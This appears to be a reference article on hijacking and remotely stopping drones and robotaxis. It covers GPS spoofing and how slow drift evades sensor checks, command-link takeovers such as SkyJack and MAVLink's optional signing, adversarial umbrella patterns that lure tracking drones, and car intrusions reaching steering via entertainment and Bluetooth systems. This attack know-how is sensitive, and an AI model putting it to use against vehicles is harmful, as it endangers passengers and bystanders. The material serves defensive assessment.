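# Hijacking of drones and self-driving cars, and remote mechanisms to disable them

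## What it means to hijack or remotely disable a vehicle

Hijacking a drone or self-driving car means taking control of its movement, or steering it with false information, without its operator's consent. The operator is the company or person responsible for running the vehicle, who may be neither its maker nor its owner. Hijackers can work from a distance because these vehicles rely on radio signals, mobile connections and remote computers, each of which they may be able to exploit. A legitimate party can use the same connections to halt the vehicle. A remote stop is any mechanism that lets someone outside a vehicle halt it or prevent it from moving. It is popularly called a "kill switch", a term used for actions as different as preventing a parked car from starting and cutting a drone's motors in mid-air.

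A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board, and a robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. Both repeat the same loop many times a second. Sensors measure the surroundings, a computer works out the vehicle's position and next move, and motors, brakes or steering carry out that move. An outsider can interfere at almost any point in the loop.

### A drone flight

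Suppose an electricity company uses a small four-rotor drone to photograph a power line. The pilot draws the route on a tablet or laptop, known as the ground station, which sends the route to the drone by radio. The flight plan may include a geofence, a boundary on a digital map that the drone's software prevents it from crossing.

In the air, the drone finds its position by satellite navigation, such as the American GPS. A receiver picks up timing signals from several satellites and computes its distance from each. The signals travel some 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak, so a low-power transmitter nearby can overpower them. Jamming drowns out a radio signal so the receiver cannot use it. In spoofing, the attacker sends counterfeit signals that the receiver accepts as real, and the drone computes a false position. Other sensors provide a partial check. Gyroscopes and accelerometers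 measure turns and changes of speed, a barometer measures height, and cameras detect obstacles. Lidar also detects obstacles, measuring distance by timing laser pulses.

The onboard computer combines these measurements and sends speed commands to each motor through the drone's internal wiring. Its software has rules for handling measurements that disagree. These rules matter because a drone that relies on its satellite receiver above all other sensors is easy to mislead.

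The radio link carries the pilot's commands to the drone and sends pictures and status reports back. If the link fails, the drone follows its lost-link behaviour, which its maker or operator has programmed in advance. It commonly hovers, lands or flies back to where it took off. Flying back requires a good position fix, so jamming the radio link and satellite navigation together removes that option.

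Many commercial drones also connect to back-end servers, the maker's or operator's computers that exchange data and commands with vehicles over the internet. An intruder on these servers can reach many aircraft. Most attacks in the threat tables of *Cybersecurity*, a page of teaching material on drones from roboticlab.eu, result in a lost link, a diverted aircraft or stolen data, but the result of a compromised ground-control system is listed as "full UAV fleet takeover" (a UAV is a drone).

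### A robotaxi trip

A passenger books a ride by phone, and the company's servers choose a car and send it the pick-up point over the mobile network. The car uses satellite navigation, but it generally also compares what its lidar and cameras detect with a detailed stored map, so false satellite signals alone tend to affect it less than they would a drone. An attacker could dazzle the cameras or lidar, or put something misleading in front of them, but would usually have to be close to the car.

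The onboard computer predicts what nearby road users will do and chooses a path. It then sends instructions to the steering, brakes and motor across the internal network, the wiring that the car's many small computers share. This shared wiring can let an attacker who breaks into a minor part reach a vital one. In 2015, two researchers reached the brakes of a Jeep on a public highway through its entertainment system. The car also receives over-the-air updates, new software sent by its maker, through its mobile connection. Anyone able to forge an update could change how every car that installs it drives.

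When the software can't handle a scene, such as an unusual road closure, the car sends a request to remote assistance, human staff who give advice or instructions while the vehicle still does its own driving. Waymo (2024), the leading American robotaxi company, likened this to phoning a friend. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driving system can use or reject the advice, and a message takes about 150 milliseconds one way from an American centre and 250 from one abroad. In February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, and they did not watch any car continuously. Remote assistance is therefore a poor way to detect a hijacking, since an agent may never notice a hijacked car that sends no request. After a shooting in Austin, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed to a similar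 limit when a vehicle, or the public, needs urgent intervention.

How much the staff can do varies by company:

- **Aurora**, which runs driverless trucks, allows advice only. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told the US Senate that nobody can remotely control a truck's steering, brakes or accelerator.
- **Waymo** lets some American staff prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph. The company said it had never done so in on-road operations in the United States, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).
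- **Tesla** sometimes has remote workers drive its cars at up to 10 mph, as a last resort, techyes (2026) reported.
- **Baidu and WeRide**, two Chinese companies, employ remote operators who can drive the vehicles, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman disputes the line between advising and driving, and argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense". For security, the strongest command the car will obey matters more than the operator's job title. Senator Edward Markey warned seven companies in a letter that hostile actors who seized an overseas assistance centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). His warning fits a fleet whose staff can drive the cars remotely, but it looks overstated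 for a fleet that accepts only advice, because an intruder could mislead those cars or leave them waiting but could not steer them.

### Four ways to lose control

People use "hacked" for several different events, and a defence against one may do nothing about another.

The simplest kind of hijacking is takeover by command, in which the attacker sends orders that the vehicle treats as genuine. The attacker might do this over the radio link, through the back-end servers or with an employee's stolen password. The aim might be to steal the drone, its cargo or the car, to use the vehicle as a weapon against people, or to hold a whole fleet to ransom. The obvious defences are good encryption and strict checks on who is sending commands.

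They do little against misdirection by false information, because the attacker sends no command. The vehicle follows its own program correctly but relies on false information about the world. For instance, roboticlab.eu lists a November 2024 incident in which Ukraine reportedly spoofed satellite signals to divert dozens of Russian attack drones into Belarus and Russia. The attacker may want to turn a weapon away, as in that case, or to land a drone where a thief is waiting, cause a crash, or get an aircraft past a geofence. The operator may notice nothing for some time, since the vehicle can keep reporting that it is on course.

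Forcing a vehicle to stop requires less of an attacker than steering it. Jamming a link, knocking out the back-end servers or forging a stop order may be enough, because the vehicle's own safety programming often then brings it to a stop. Motives include disruption, such as blocking a junction or grounding a delivery service, and ransom, where the attacker demands money from the company to let its vehicles move again. A robber might also stop a car to get at the person inside.

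Vehicles also fail without an attacker, as part of ordinary operation. Hively (2026) noted in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that riders have reported sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. An outage in the Chinese city of Wuhan left robotaxis standing in the road. An operator may be unable to tell such a fault from an attack in the first minutes, so a plan for stopping vehicles has to work before anyone knows the cause.

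### Kinds of remote stop

An immobiliser prevents a parked vehicle from starting. It is useful in cases of theft and unpaid hire. It is the least dangerous kind of remote disabling because it never acts on a moving vehicle, though it can still strand someone somewhere unsafe. It has no effect on a car already being driven away until the car next stops.

A controlled slowdown makes a moving car reduce speed and stop, preferably out of traffic. The goal is a safe state, the condition a vehicle should reach when it cannot or must not continue. Regulators of self-driving cars call this a minimal risk condition. Stopping requires working brakes. Pulling over, the most careful way to stop, also requires steering, sensors and driving software, so it may fail if an attacker has corrupted that software.

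A drone cannot pull over and wait as a car can. A four-rotor drone can hover only until its battery runs down, and a winged one usually cannot hover at all, so the nearest equivalent is a commanded landing, either on the spot or at a chosen site. Landing this way requires working motors, and reaching a chosen site also requires an accurate position. Flight termination instead deliberately ends the flight at once, for example by cutting the motors or releasing a parachute. Engineers can give the termination system its own radio and battery so that it works when the main computer does not. Without a parachute, a drone that loses its motors at 100 metres hits whatever is below it about five seconds later.

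A geofence, by contrast, is a standing limit that needs no live connection once the map is on board. It becomes a remote stop if someone can change the map from outside, because a new boundary can confine a vehicle or keep it out of a district. A geofence is also only as reliable as the vehicle's estimate of its position. A permission lease is a signed permission to operate that expires unless someone renews it, so withholding renewal stops the vehicle without a stop order. An attacker cannot defeat the lease by jamming, but a long network failure would also stop legitimately operated vehicles.

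An emergency button inside the vehicle differs from a remote mechanism because the person pressing it is present and usually has their own safety in mind. The button needs no radio link to the outside, so nobody can press it from another country or press a thousand of them at once. In a robotaxi, it typically sends the driving system a request to pull over, while in some test vehicles it disconnects the automated controls directly. Neither type helps when the car is empty or the thief is in the seat, and neither gives the operator control of the vehicle.

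The central difficulty is that any channel that can stop a hijacked vehicle can also stop a healthy one. To work against a hijacker, a stop order has to override whatever the vehicle is doing. The electronics that receive it can check the sender's credentials but not the sender's motives, and a thief, a resentful employee or an official acting beyond the law could obtain those credentials. Weakening the channel, for instance by letting the driving software refuse an order, makes both healthy and hijacked vehicles harder to stop. Aurora's design takes a similar approach by leaving out remote control, which Interiano points out shuts out external actors as well as the company's own staff. But a stop order to such a truck then depends on the driving software to carry it out, which is no help if an intruder has altered that software.

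### How many vehicles there are

Robotaxi fleets are small compared with the world's car traffic, but they are growing fast. Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), with an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In China, Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and a target of 3,500 by year-end in a stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026).

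Counts of Tesla's fleet differ. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) cites a crowd-sourced tracker that put the whole fleet at just over 1,300 in early December. *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (Teslarati, 2026) reported that the Texas state register alone listed 1,507 Teslas for driverless operation on 17 November, but cautioned that a registered car may not be carrying riders. Using the lower figure, these four fleets total nearly 10,000 vehicles. That total excludes Baidu, whose third-quarter results (Baidu, 2026) gave no fleet size but reported service in 30 cities and about 34 million autonomous kilometres in three months.

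Drones are far more numerous. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 837,513 registered in November 2025, including 453,635 commercial and 371,334 recreational registrations, according to its *Drones by the Numbers* (2025). The agency forecasts that the active commercial fleet will grow from about 424,000 at the end of 2025 to 540,000 by the end of 2030, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA reports lower drone commercial registrations but stronger forecast growth* (2026). Nobody knows how much drones fly because, as the FAA acknowledges, operators need not report their flights. One partial measure is the number of permissions the agency grants for flights in controlled airspace, mostly around airports. It granted 688,716 in the first eleven months of 2025, about 2,000 a day and 9.2% more than a year earlier, according to DroneXL (2026).

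For a remote stop, the number of vehicles under one operator's control matters as much as the total number. America's drones belong to hundreds of thousands of owners, whereas a robotaxi company runs its cars through its own back-end servers and often keeps many of them in one city. Herger (2026), citing Bloomberg in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports more than 1,200 Waymo vehicles in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles. A single stop order, genuine or forged, could in principle reach all of a company's cars in a city at once.

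## Assessing how a drone can be taken over or led off course

Because drones have many different owners, an attacker usually has to attack them one at a time. Anyone assessing a fleet has to check the three main points of attack: the satellite receiver, the radio link that carries the pilot's commands and, on drones that steer by camera, the software that interprets the images.

### How false satellite signals move a drone

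The format of civil GPS signals is public so that any company can build a receiver. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* pointed out that civil GPS, unlike the military version, has no encryption and gives the receiver no way to confirm who sent the signal. Anyone who can generate the right patterns can therefore imitate a satellite. An expert quoted in The Insider's *Lithuania says Russia can falsify GPS signals up to 280 miles deep* said the imitation only has to be slightly "louder" than the original.

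A crude spoofer jams the receiver first, then sends a false signal while the receiver searches for a new one. A more sophisticated spoofer starts with signals that almost match the real ones, then gradually shifts them away from the real ones. The receiver never loses its fix, so the pilot gets no warning.

The drone's own controller then turns the false position into real movement. Suppose a drone is hovering over a mark on the ground, and the attacker makes its computed position drift east at 1 metre per second. The controller treats this as a real drift, perhaps caused by wind, and corrects it by flying west at the same speed. The computed position stays close to the mark while the drone itself leaves:

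real position = intended position − false offset

After a minute, the false offset is 60 metres east, so the drone is 60 metres west of where it should be. The pilot's map still shows a steady hover because it plots the computed position.

A drone's accelerometers can't reliably reveal that it is being led slowly off course. The computer can add up their readings to estimate speed and then distance, but a small constant error in an accelerometer produces a position error that grows with the square of time. An error of 0.05 m/s², about half a percent of gravity, adds up to ½ × 0.05 × 60² = 90 metres in a minute. A drone led off course at 1 metre per second moves only 60 metres in that time, so the computer can't distinguish the attack from sensor error. The acceleration at the start may not reveal the attack either. If the attacker takes 20 seconds to build up to 1 metre per second, the drone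 accelerates at only 0.05 m/s², the same size as the error.

A downward camera does much better because it measures movement over the ground directly. If a drone at a height of 20 metres drifts at 1 metre per second, the ground moves across the camera's view at about 3 degrees per second. If the drone were hovering, the ground would barely move. Software that compares the measured movement with the expected movement can detect the mismatch within seconds. The camera is less useful in darkness or fog, over water or fresh snow, and at greater heights. At 120 metres, the same drift moves the ground across the view at only about half a degree per second.

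### The White Sands test

A University of Texas team, invited by the US Department of Homeland Security, tried such an attack on a real drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as an unmodified Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter about five feet long. It cost $80,000 and was similar to drones that police forces used.

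The drone hovered about 18 metres above a sandy basin while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The spoofer captured the receiver at once and then introduced a false velocity. The drone moved in the opposite direction, as in the example above. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control.

The vertical tests showed that the Hornet Mini was vulnerable even though it took its height from an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported, because its software still used GPS vertical speed when it estimated height. In each of the last three demonstrations, the drone dropped sharply when the spoofer simulated a climb. A second sensor is therefore only a partial safeguard if the software blends its readings with those of a receiver that an attacker controls. This weakness is easy to miss in a specification, so a buyer should ask how the software combines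 sensor readings, as well as which sensors are on board.

The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called the test the first unequivocal demonstration that spoofing could take control of a drone. Unmanned Systems Technology's trade report, *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012), was more restrained, saying the test proved that taking over an unprotected drone was feasible "in ideal conditions". Both descriptions are fair. The team had a clear line of sight and knew where the drone was and what it was trying to do. A thief facing a delivery drone on an unknown route would have none of these advantages.

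Steering a drone is also much harder than making it crash. Shepard and colleagues considered a crash easy to cause, but explained that fine control requires the attacker to know the drone's true position to within metres in real time, predict how its autopilot will react, and estimate the path it is trying to follow.

*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) defines a drone as captured once the spoofer can eventually dictate the position and velocity that the drone computes for itself. An overt attacker makes no effort to avoid alarms, while a covert one tries to stay below the detection thresholds of both the GPS receiver and the software that compares its readings with those of other sensors. The analysis found that a covert attacker could potentially take a drone far from its flight plan without triggering an alarm. In the field test,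 however, the researchers gained only rudimentary control of a rotor-driven drone before navigation errors made it crash. Operators should therefore plan mainly for a crash or a lost aircraft, since a controlled theft is less likely.

GPS spoofing takes less skill and money than it once did. The Texas spoofer cost about $1,000 to build, according to Live Science's *Drones Vulnerable to GPS Takeover, Test Shows*, but it took rare expertise. Shepard and colleagues estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers worldwide knew enough to build one from scratch in a year of dedicated work. They added that an off-the-shelf signal simulator would be too crude for a seamless takeover but good enough to confuse a commercial drone. Gaspar, Ferreira and colleagues later studied the same attack with cheap software-defined radios in *Capture of UAVs through GPS spoofing Using Low-Cost SDR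 Platforms*.

### Iran and the captured American drone

In December 2011, six months before the White Sands test, Iran obtained an American RQ-170 surveillance drone with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it head for its base in Afghanistan using only GPS. The engineer said Iran had then supplied false coordinates so that the drone landed in Iran as if it were at its base.

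Shepard and colleagues called the claim highly questionable because the aircraft should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to imitate. Some experts suggested that Iran might have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones, if the drone's programming allowed it to fall back on civil GPS. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened. The White Sands result doesn't settle the question either, because the Hornet Mini relied on civil GPS from the start.

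Even so, the suggested method of attack is worth checking for in any drone. Designers often add a fallback so that an aircraft can keep flying when its best source of position fails. If the fallback is easier to forge, an attacker can jam the better source to force the drone to rely on it.

### Ukrainian drones in NATO countries

The 2026 incidents around the Baltic involve far more aircraft. Ukraine has been sending long-range attack drones against Russian oil ports near St Petersburg, and some have come down in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania instead. Drones entered all three Baltic states within about 48 hours in March, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). One hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station. Another struck a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and a Romanian F-16 shot one down over Estonia on 19 May, according to Defense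 News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (2026). The incursions continued into the autumn. Sytas and Golubkova counted at least four drones in Baltic airspace on one night in November in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

One explanation, from ERR's summary of a report in *The Telegraph*, is that Russia first jams the drones' receivers from Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, and then transmits a stronger false signal. This signal makes the drones calculate that they are much deeper inside Russia than they are, so they turn west. The hovering drone in the earlier example also flies west because its computed position is too far east.

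The clearest official finding comes from Finland, where police and border guards concluded in September that four drones found in March and April were Ukrainian, carried explosives and had not been aimed at Finland. Strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had pushed them off course, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*. The investigators examined the drones, analysed monitoring data and exchanged information with Ukraine and other countries, according to Antena 3's *Finlanda confirmă că cele patru drone ucrainene căzute pe teritoriul său*. They reported jamming but did not mention spoofing. A jammed drone has to rely on sensors whose errors grow with time, so wind can carry it a long way without anyone steering it. In the quoted statement, the investigators did not say who was jamming, although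 Antena 3 blamed Russia.

Estonia's defence minister said the drone shot down in May was "most likely" Ukrainian and had gone off course after jamming, according to WTOP News' *The Baltic flank is now a live escalation zone* (2026). In March the head of Estonia's security service had said without qualification that the Auvere drone was Ukrainian. But ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident* reports that prosecutors closed that case in October because the explosion had left too little wreckage to determine the drone's origin, and that the security service found no sign of a deliberate act against Estonia.

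It remains disputed whether Russia is deliberately sending drones into NATO countries. Ukraine's foreign minister said Ukrainian investigations had proved that Russia diverted them deliberately. In March, Western officials were still describing the incidents as accidents, and Military Times noted that the diversions might be a by-product of Russia defending its ports. It added that some targets were as much as 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, far enough for small navigational errors to become large.

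Lithuania's communications regulator says Russia increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad from three in early 2025 to 36 by May 2026, and that their false signals reach up to 450 kilometres. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* noted that the official who gave the range did not explain how the regulator had measured it, and that Moscow has frequently denied such interference. Even if the figures are right, they are evidence of Russia's capability and do not establish its intentions.

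The findings make a convincing case that interference caused many of these diversions, but a weaker one that anyone deliberately steered the drones into NATO territory. The difference matters little to a civilian operator, because a survey drone within range of such transmitters could lose its position even if nobody is targeting it. Its operator therefore has reason to plan for interference on any flight there.

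### Defending a drone's navigation

Shepard and colleagues warned that spoofing had no quick, easy and cheap remedy, and this is still true. Each defence detects some attacks and misses others.

The simplest spoofing detectors are power meters, which detect when the total radio energy reaching the receiver is suspiciously high. They can expose a spoofer that drowns out the real satellites, but they usually miss one whose signals are only slightly stronger than the genuine ones. Other receivers check for distortion where the true and false signals overlap, but reflections from buildings can cause similar distortion, particularly when the receiver is moving.

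Antennas with several elements can instead detect a spoofer by the direction of its signals and reject them. Genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all come from one place. ERR reports that Ramsey Faragher, who heads Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation, told *The Telegraph* that such antennas are the long-term answer but are currently expensive. They also add weight, which is a problem for small drones. An attacker with several transmitters in different places would be harder to detect.

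Signal authentication lets the receiver check who wrote the navigation message. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has offered it free to civil users since July 2025 through OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). Each satellite sends its orbit and clock data with a short code that it computes using a secret key. The receiver stores the message until the satellite publishes the key about half a minute later, then checks that the key belongs to Galileo and that the code matches. A forger can't produce the right code in time because the key is still secret when the message goes out. Authentication of this kind would hamper the Texas spoofer, which worked partly because it could predict the contents of the GPS message.

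OSNMA has several limits that a buyer should know about:

- It authenticates the message but not its time of arrival, from which the receiver computes distance. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals after a short delay can still shift the position.
- The check comes late. In the half minute before the key arrives, the drone in the earlier example would already have moved 30 metres.
- The receiver needs a roughly correct clock from another source, or an attacker could use keys that Galileo has already published. This is a practical concern, since Faragher says Russia also transmits false times that are years or decades out.
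- It covers only Galileo. GPS has no equivalent on its civil signals, so a receiver that mixes the two without distinguishing between them remains exposed.
- It cannot restore a signal that someone is jamming.

For a drone that flies low over varied ground in daylight, the best protection is probably a receiver that supports OSNMA and a downward camera, with software that checks the camera data against the satellite position. The camera can detect false signals that pass the receiver's checks and slowly pull the drone off course, and it keeps working under jamming. Ukraine has drones that navigate by camera and terrain recognition and attack targets almost 500 kilometres from their operators, according to ERR. Long flights over water or at night need a directional antenna or much better inertial sensors.

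Detecting an attack helps only if the drone then responds sensibly. Flying back to its launch point using the same false position would make matters worse. Shepard and colleagues recommended that civil drones over 18 pounds (about 8 kilograms) should pass four standard spoofing scenarios in a laboratory. In each scenario, the navigation system must either be unaffected or detect the attack. They also recommended that drones switch to flying without GPS when they detect spoofing. An operator can write a similar requirement into a purchase contract, even if the law does not require it.

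### Taking over the command link

The command link on early consumer drones could be very easy to take over. In December 2013 the security researcher Samy Kamkar published SkyJack, a drone that hijacked other drones. It targeted the Parrot AR.Drone, a popular model that people flew from a phone over a Wi-Fi network with no password or encryption. SkyJack looked for these networks, disconnected the owner's phone and took its place, which the drone could not detect because it had no way to distinguish one phone from another.

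In 2016, Jonathan Andersson, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, showed that a radio link with some protection could also be hijacked. He built a device to take over hobby aircraft that use DSMx, a radio system in which the controller and receiver hop between frequencies in a pattern that depends on a shared secret. Frequency hopping helps many radios operate without interfering with each other, but it doesn't prove who is transmitting. Andersson's device could work out the secret by listening to the link. It then sent commands timed so that the aircraft accepted them and rejected its owner's.

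Both attacks are now mainly of historical interest, since neither would work against a link with sound encryption and authentication, which large manufacturers generally build into current models. Older, hobby and custom-built drones still need checking. Drones with more than one link do too, because an attacker needs only the weakest link that accepts commands. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) lists direct radio, Wi-Fi, mobile networks, satellite and relays through other drones as possible connections.

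Many commercial and custom-built drones exchange messages with their ground stations in MAVLink, an open format. Its first version had no authentication. Anyone who could get a correctly formatted message onto the link could order the drone to land, change its route or alter its settings. Version 2 added optional signing, which works as follows:

1. The operator gives the drone and ground station the same secret key, preferably over a cable.
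2. The sender adds a timestamp to each message and computes a 48-bit signature from the message, the timestamp and the key.
3. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the result differs, it rejects the message.
4. It also rejects a message whose timestamp is no later than the last one it accepted on that connection, so an attacker can't record a valid command and send it again.

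Guessing a signature would succeed about once in 280 trillion attempts, so an attacker is much more likely to steal the key. The drone and its ground station hold the same key, so an attacker can get it by stealing the ground station or copying a configuration file. If a company uses one key for its whole fleet, a single theft exposes every aircraft. Separate keys limit the damage, but the company has to track them and replace any it loses.

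An eavesdropper can read a signed MAVLink message unless the link is also encrypted, although Rout and Kumar describe MAVLink as typically providing confidentiality as well as authentication. Signing also doesn't prevent jamming, which triggers the drone's lost-link behaviour. It protects only MAVLink traffic, so a drone that rejects every unsigned message from the ground station may still accept commands from an insecure handheld controller on a separate radio.

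The main weakness in 2026 is that signing remains optional. A drone that supports it but has no key installed accepts unsigned commands. An operator should therefore remove each aircraft's propellers, send it a harmless unsigned command on every link, and confirm that it refuses. This test also matters for remote stop orders, because anyone who can reach an unsigned link can forge a stop order on it.

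### Deceiving the vision software

Some drones steer partly using camera images. A common example is a drone that follows a person, which filmmakers use for action shots and some American police departments use to track people. The person being followed can exploit the drone's reliance on its camera without interfering with its navigation signals or command link.

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) uses a printed umbrella to draw in a drone that is following a person. The work, from the University of California, Irvine, appeared at NDSS, a leading computer security conference, in February 2026. The attack exploits how the drone judges distance. The drone's software draws a box around the person in each camera frame, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. A smaller box normally means that the person is moving away, so the drone closes in.

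When the person opens the umbrella towards the drone, its pattern makes the software draw the box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. If the box shrinks to half its original height, the drone has to halve its distance to restore the size, for example from 12 metres to 6. The team also designed patterns with smaller shapes nested inside larger ones. As the drone approaches, the software tracks a smaller and smaller part, so the drone keeps moving closer.

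The team first attacked tracking software whose internal workings they knew. The nested patterns brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, but for safety a researcher was carrying it by hand and walking forward until the tracking box returned to its original size. The trials show that the patterns work on the software, but they are weaker evidence that a drone in flight, with wind and its own safety checks, would come as close.

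The tests on commercial drones are better evidence of the practical risk. The team flew three models ten times each, without knowing how their software worked:

| Drone | Starting distance | Result in ten flights |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Six came within 9 m, close enough for a net gun; three of these came within 6 m; none crashed |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Six crashed |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Eight crashed |

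In a separate demonstration, the researchers captured the Mini 4 Pro with a net gun. They suspect that the Mini 4 Pro has a check on its tracking software that the two lighter drones lack. Ten flights per model is a small sample, and only one of the umbrella designs fooled the commercial drones, a pattern that looked roughly like a standing person and lacked the nested shapes. The attack also works only on a drone that is following someone, so it would not affect a survey drone on a fixed route.

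Existing defences did poorly. PercepGuard, which checks whether the tracked box moves as a pedestrian would, detected the basic attack about 61% of the time, but only 3% once the researchers had adapted the pattern to evade it. VOGUES, which compares the tracker with a separate system for detecting people and their poses, raised an alarm for the adapted attack 52% of the time and for an ordinary umbrella 66% of the time, so an operator could hardly rely on its warnings. However, the researchers ran these tests on software they knew, and haven't shown that the adapted patterns also fool commercial drones.

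A better defence would measure distance without using the box. A laser or ultrasonic rangefinder could stop the drone at a minimum distance from the person, however small the box became, but it has a narrow view and may miss a thin umbrella edge. Some drones use paired cameras to avoid collisions, but Xie and colleagues point to earlier work that deceived such cameras with projected light. That attack works from about 6 metres, and the umbrella attack reached that distance in three of the ten Mini 4 Pro flights.

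The pilot can also cancel the tracking, since the controller's screen shows the box shrinking. But in one flight the Mini 4 Pro was moving forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5, a combined speed of about 5.6. At that speed it would cover its 12-metre starting distance in just over two seconds. A pilot or a remote stop would probably act too late, so the drone itself has to enforce the minimum distance.

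## Assessing how a self-driving or connected car can be taken over

Cars have more entry points for an attacker than drones do, but few of them lead to the steering or brakes. A fleet assessment should establish how many vehicles an attacker could reach through each entry point, and whether that would give access to driving controls or only to convenience functions such as locks and wipers.

Most of the evidence comes from ordinary connected cars, which have a mobile data link and a person at the wheel. Researchers can buy one and take it apart, which is harder with a robotaxi. The findings partly apply to robotaxis too, because many are production cars with a driving computer and extra sensors added.

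| Route | Where the attacker has to be | Vehicles within reach | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment system or phone connection | Near the car, or anywhere if the flaw is open to the mobile network | One at a time | Steering and brakes (Jeep, 2015); steering without brakes (Nissan Leaf, 2025) |
| Servers behind the customer app | Anywhere | Any customer's car | Unlocking the car, starting and stopping the engine |
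| Over-the-air updates | Inside the maker's release system | Every car that installs the update | In principle, everything the software controls |
| Remote assistance | Inside the operator's systems | Potentially the whole fleet | In principle, false advice, or slow driving where the company allows it |
| Patterns that mislead the driving software | In a car just ahead | One | Wrong turns, in simulation |
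| Malware inside a lidar sensor | Within about 90 metres, once the malware is in place | Potentially every car with an infected sensor | Emergency stop or collision |

### Through the car's own electronics

A car's small computers usually communicate over a type of shared wiring called CAN (controller area network). A basic CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so the brake computer can't distinguish a genuine order from one an intruder sends from another part of the car.

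In the best-known case, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering and brakes in 2015 through its Uconnect entertainment system, according to Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy*. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to install corrected software, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. The researchers attacked one car, but the same flaw can exist in every car of a model, and an attacker could take them over one after another through the mobile network.

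Ten years later, Evdokimov and Motspan (2025), in *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*, reached the steering of an electric car built in 2020. They and their colleagues at the security company PCAutomotive first broke in over Bluetooth, which required being near the car while its pairing menu was open. After that, they used the car's mobile connection, which worked from any distance. Their slides list commands for the mirrors, door locks, horn, wipers, lights and steering wheel.

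SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) adds the windows to that list, and reports that the team could turn the wheel while the car was moving, track its location and record conversations inside. The team did not gain control of the throttle or brakes, according to centro.co.il's *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet* (2025). The steering command went to the driver-assistance computer, which is designed to be able to turn the wheel. Each new assistance feature therefore gives an intruder another component to target. A driver with both hands on the wheel might be able to resist a false steering command, but an empty robotaxi has nobody to do so.

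The Volkswagen ID.4 research did not go as far. In November 2026, PCA Cyber Security, a firm whose head of security assessment also contributed to the Leaf work, demonstrated the attack to *The Times* in Budapest. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* reports that the team could turn up the heating, operate the wipers and sunroof, display messages on the screen, track the car's location, read a connected phone's texts and contacts, and record a conversation through the emergency-call microphone. The attacker has to come within Bluetooth range, for example by driving nearby, and trick the car or its driver into accepting the pairing.

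Volkswagen said the safety of its customers was never at risk. That is fair for the steering and brakes, which the team did not control, but it understates the danger of a flaw that lets a stranger switch off the wipers in heavy rain.

### How separate networks contain an intruder

Carmakers can limit such intrusions by dividing the wiring into several networks and putting a gateway between them. The gateway is a small computer that reads each message and passes on only the types on its list. The entertainment screen needs to receive the car's speed, but it doesn't need to send anything to the brakes. If the list leaves out brake commands from the screen, the gateway will block them even when an intruder has taken over the screen.

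The Leaf had a gateway of this kind, but its list allowed too wide a range of messages, including the diagnostic commands that workshops use to test individual parts. Evdokimov and Motspan include this poor filtering between the entertainment side and the car's other networks among the vulnerabilities they found. A stricter gateway would refuse diagnostic commands while the car is moving, or unless a mechanic has connected an authorised tool.

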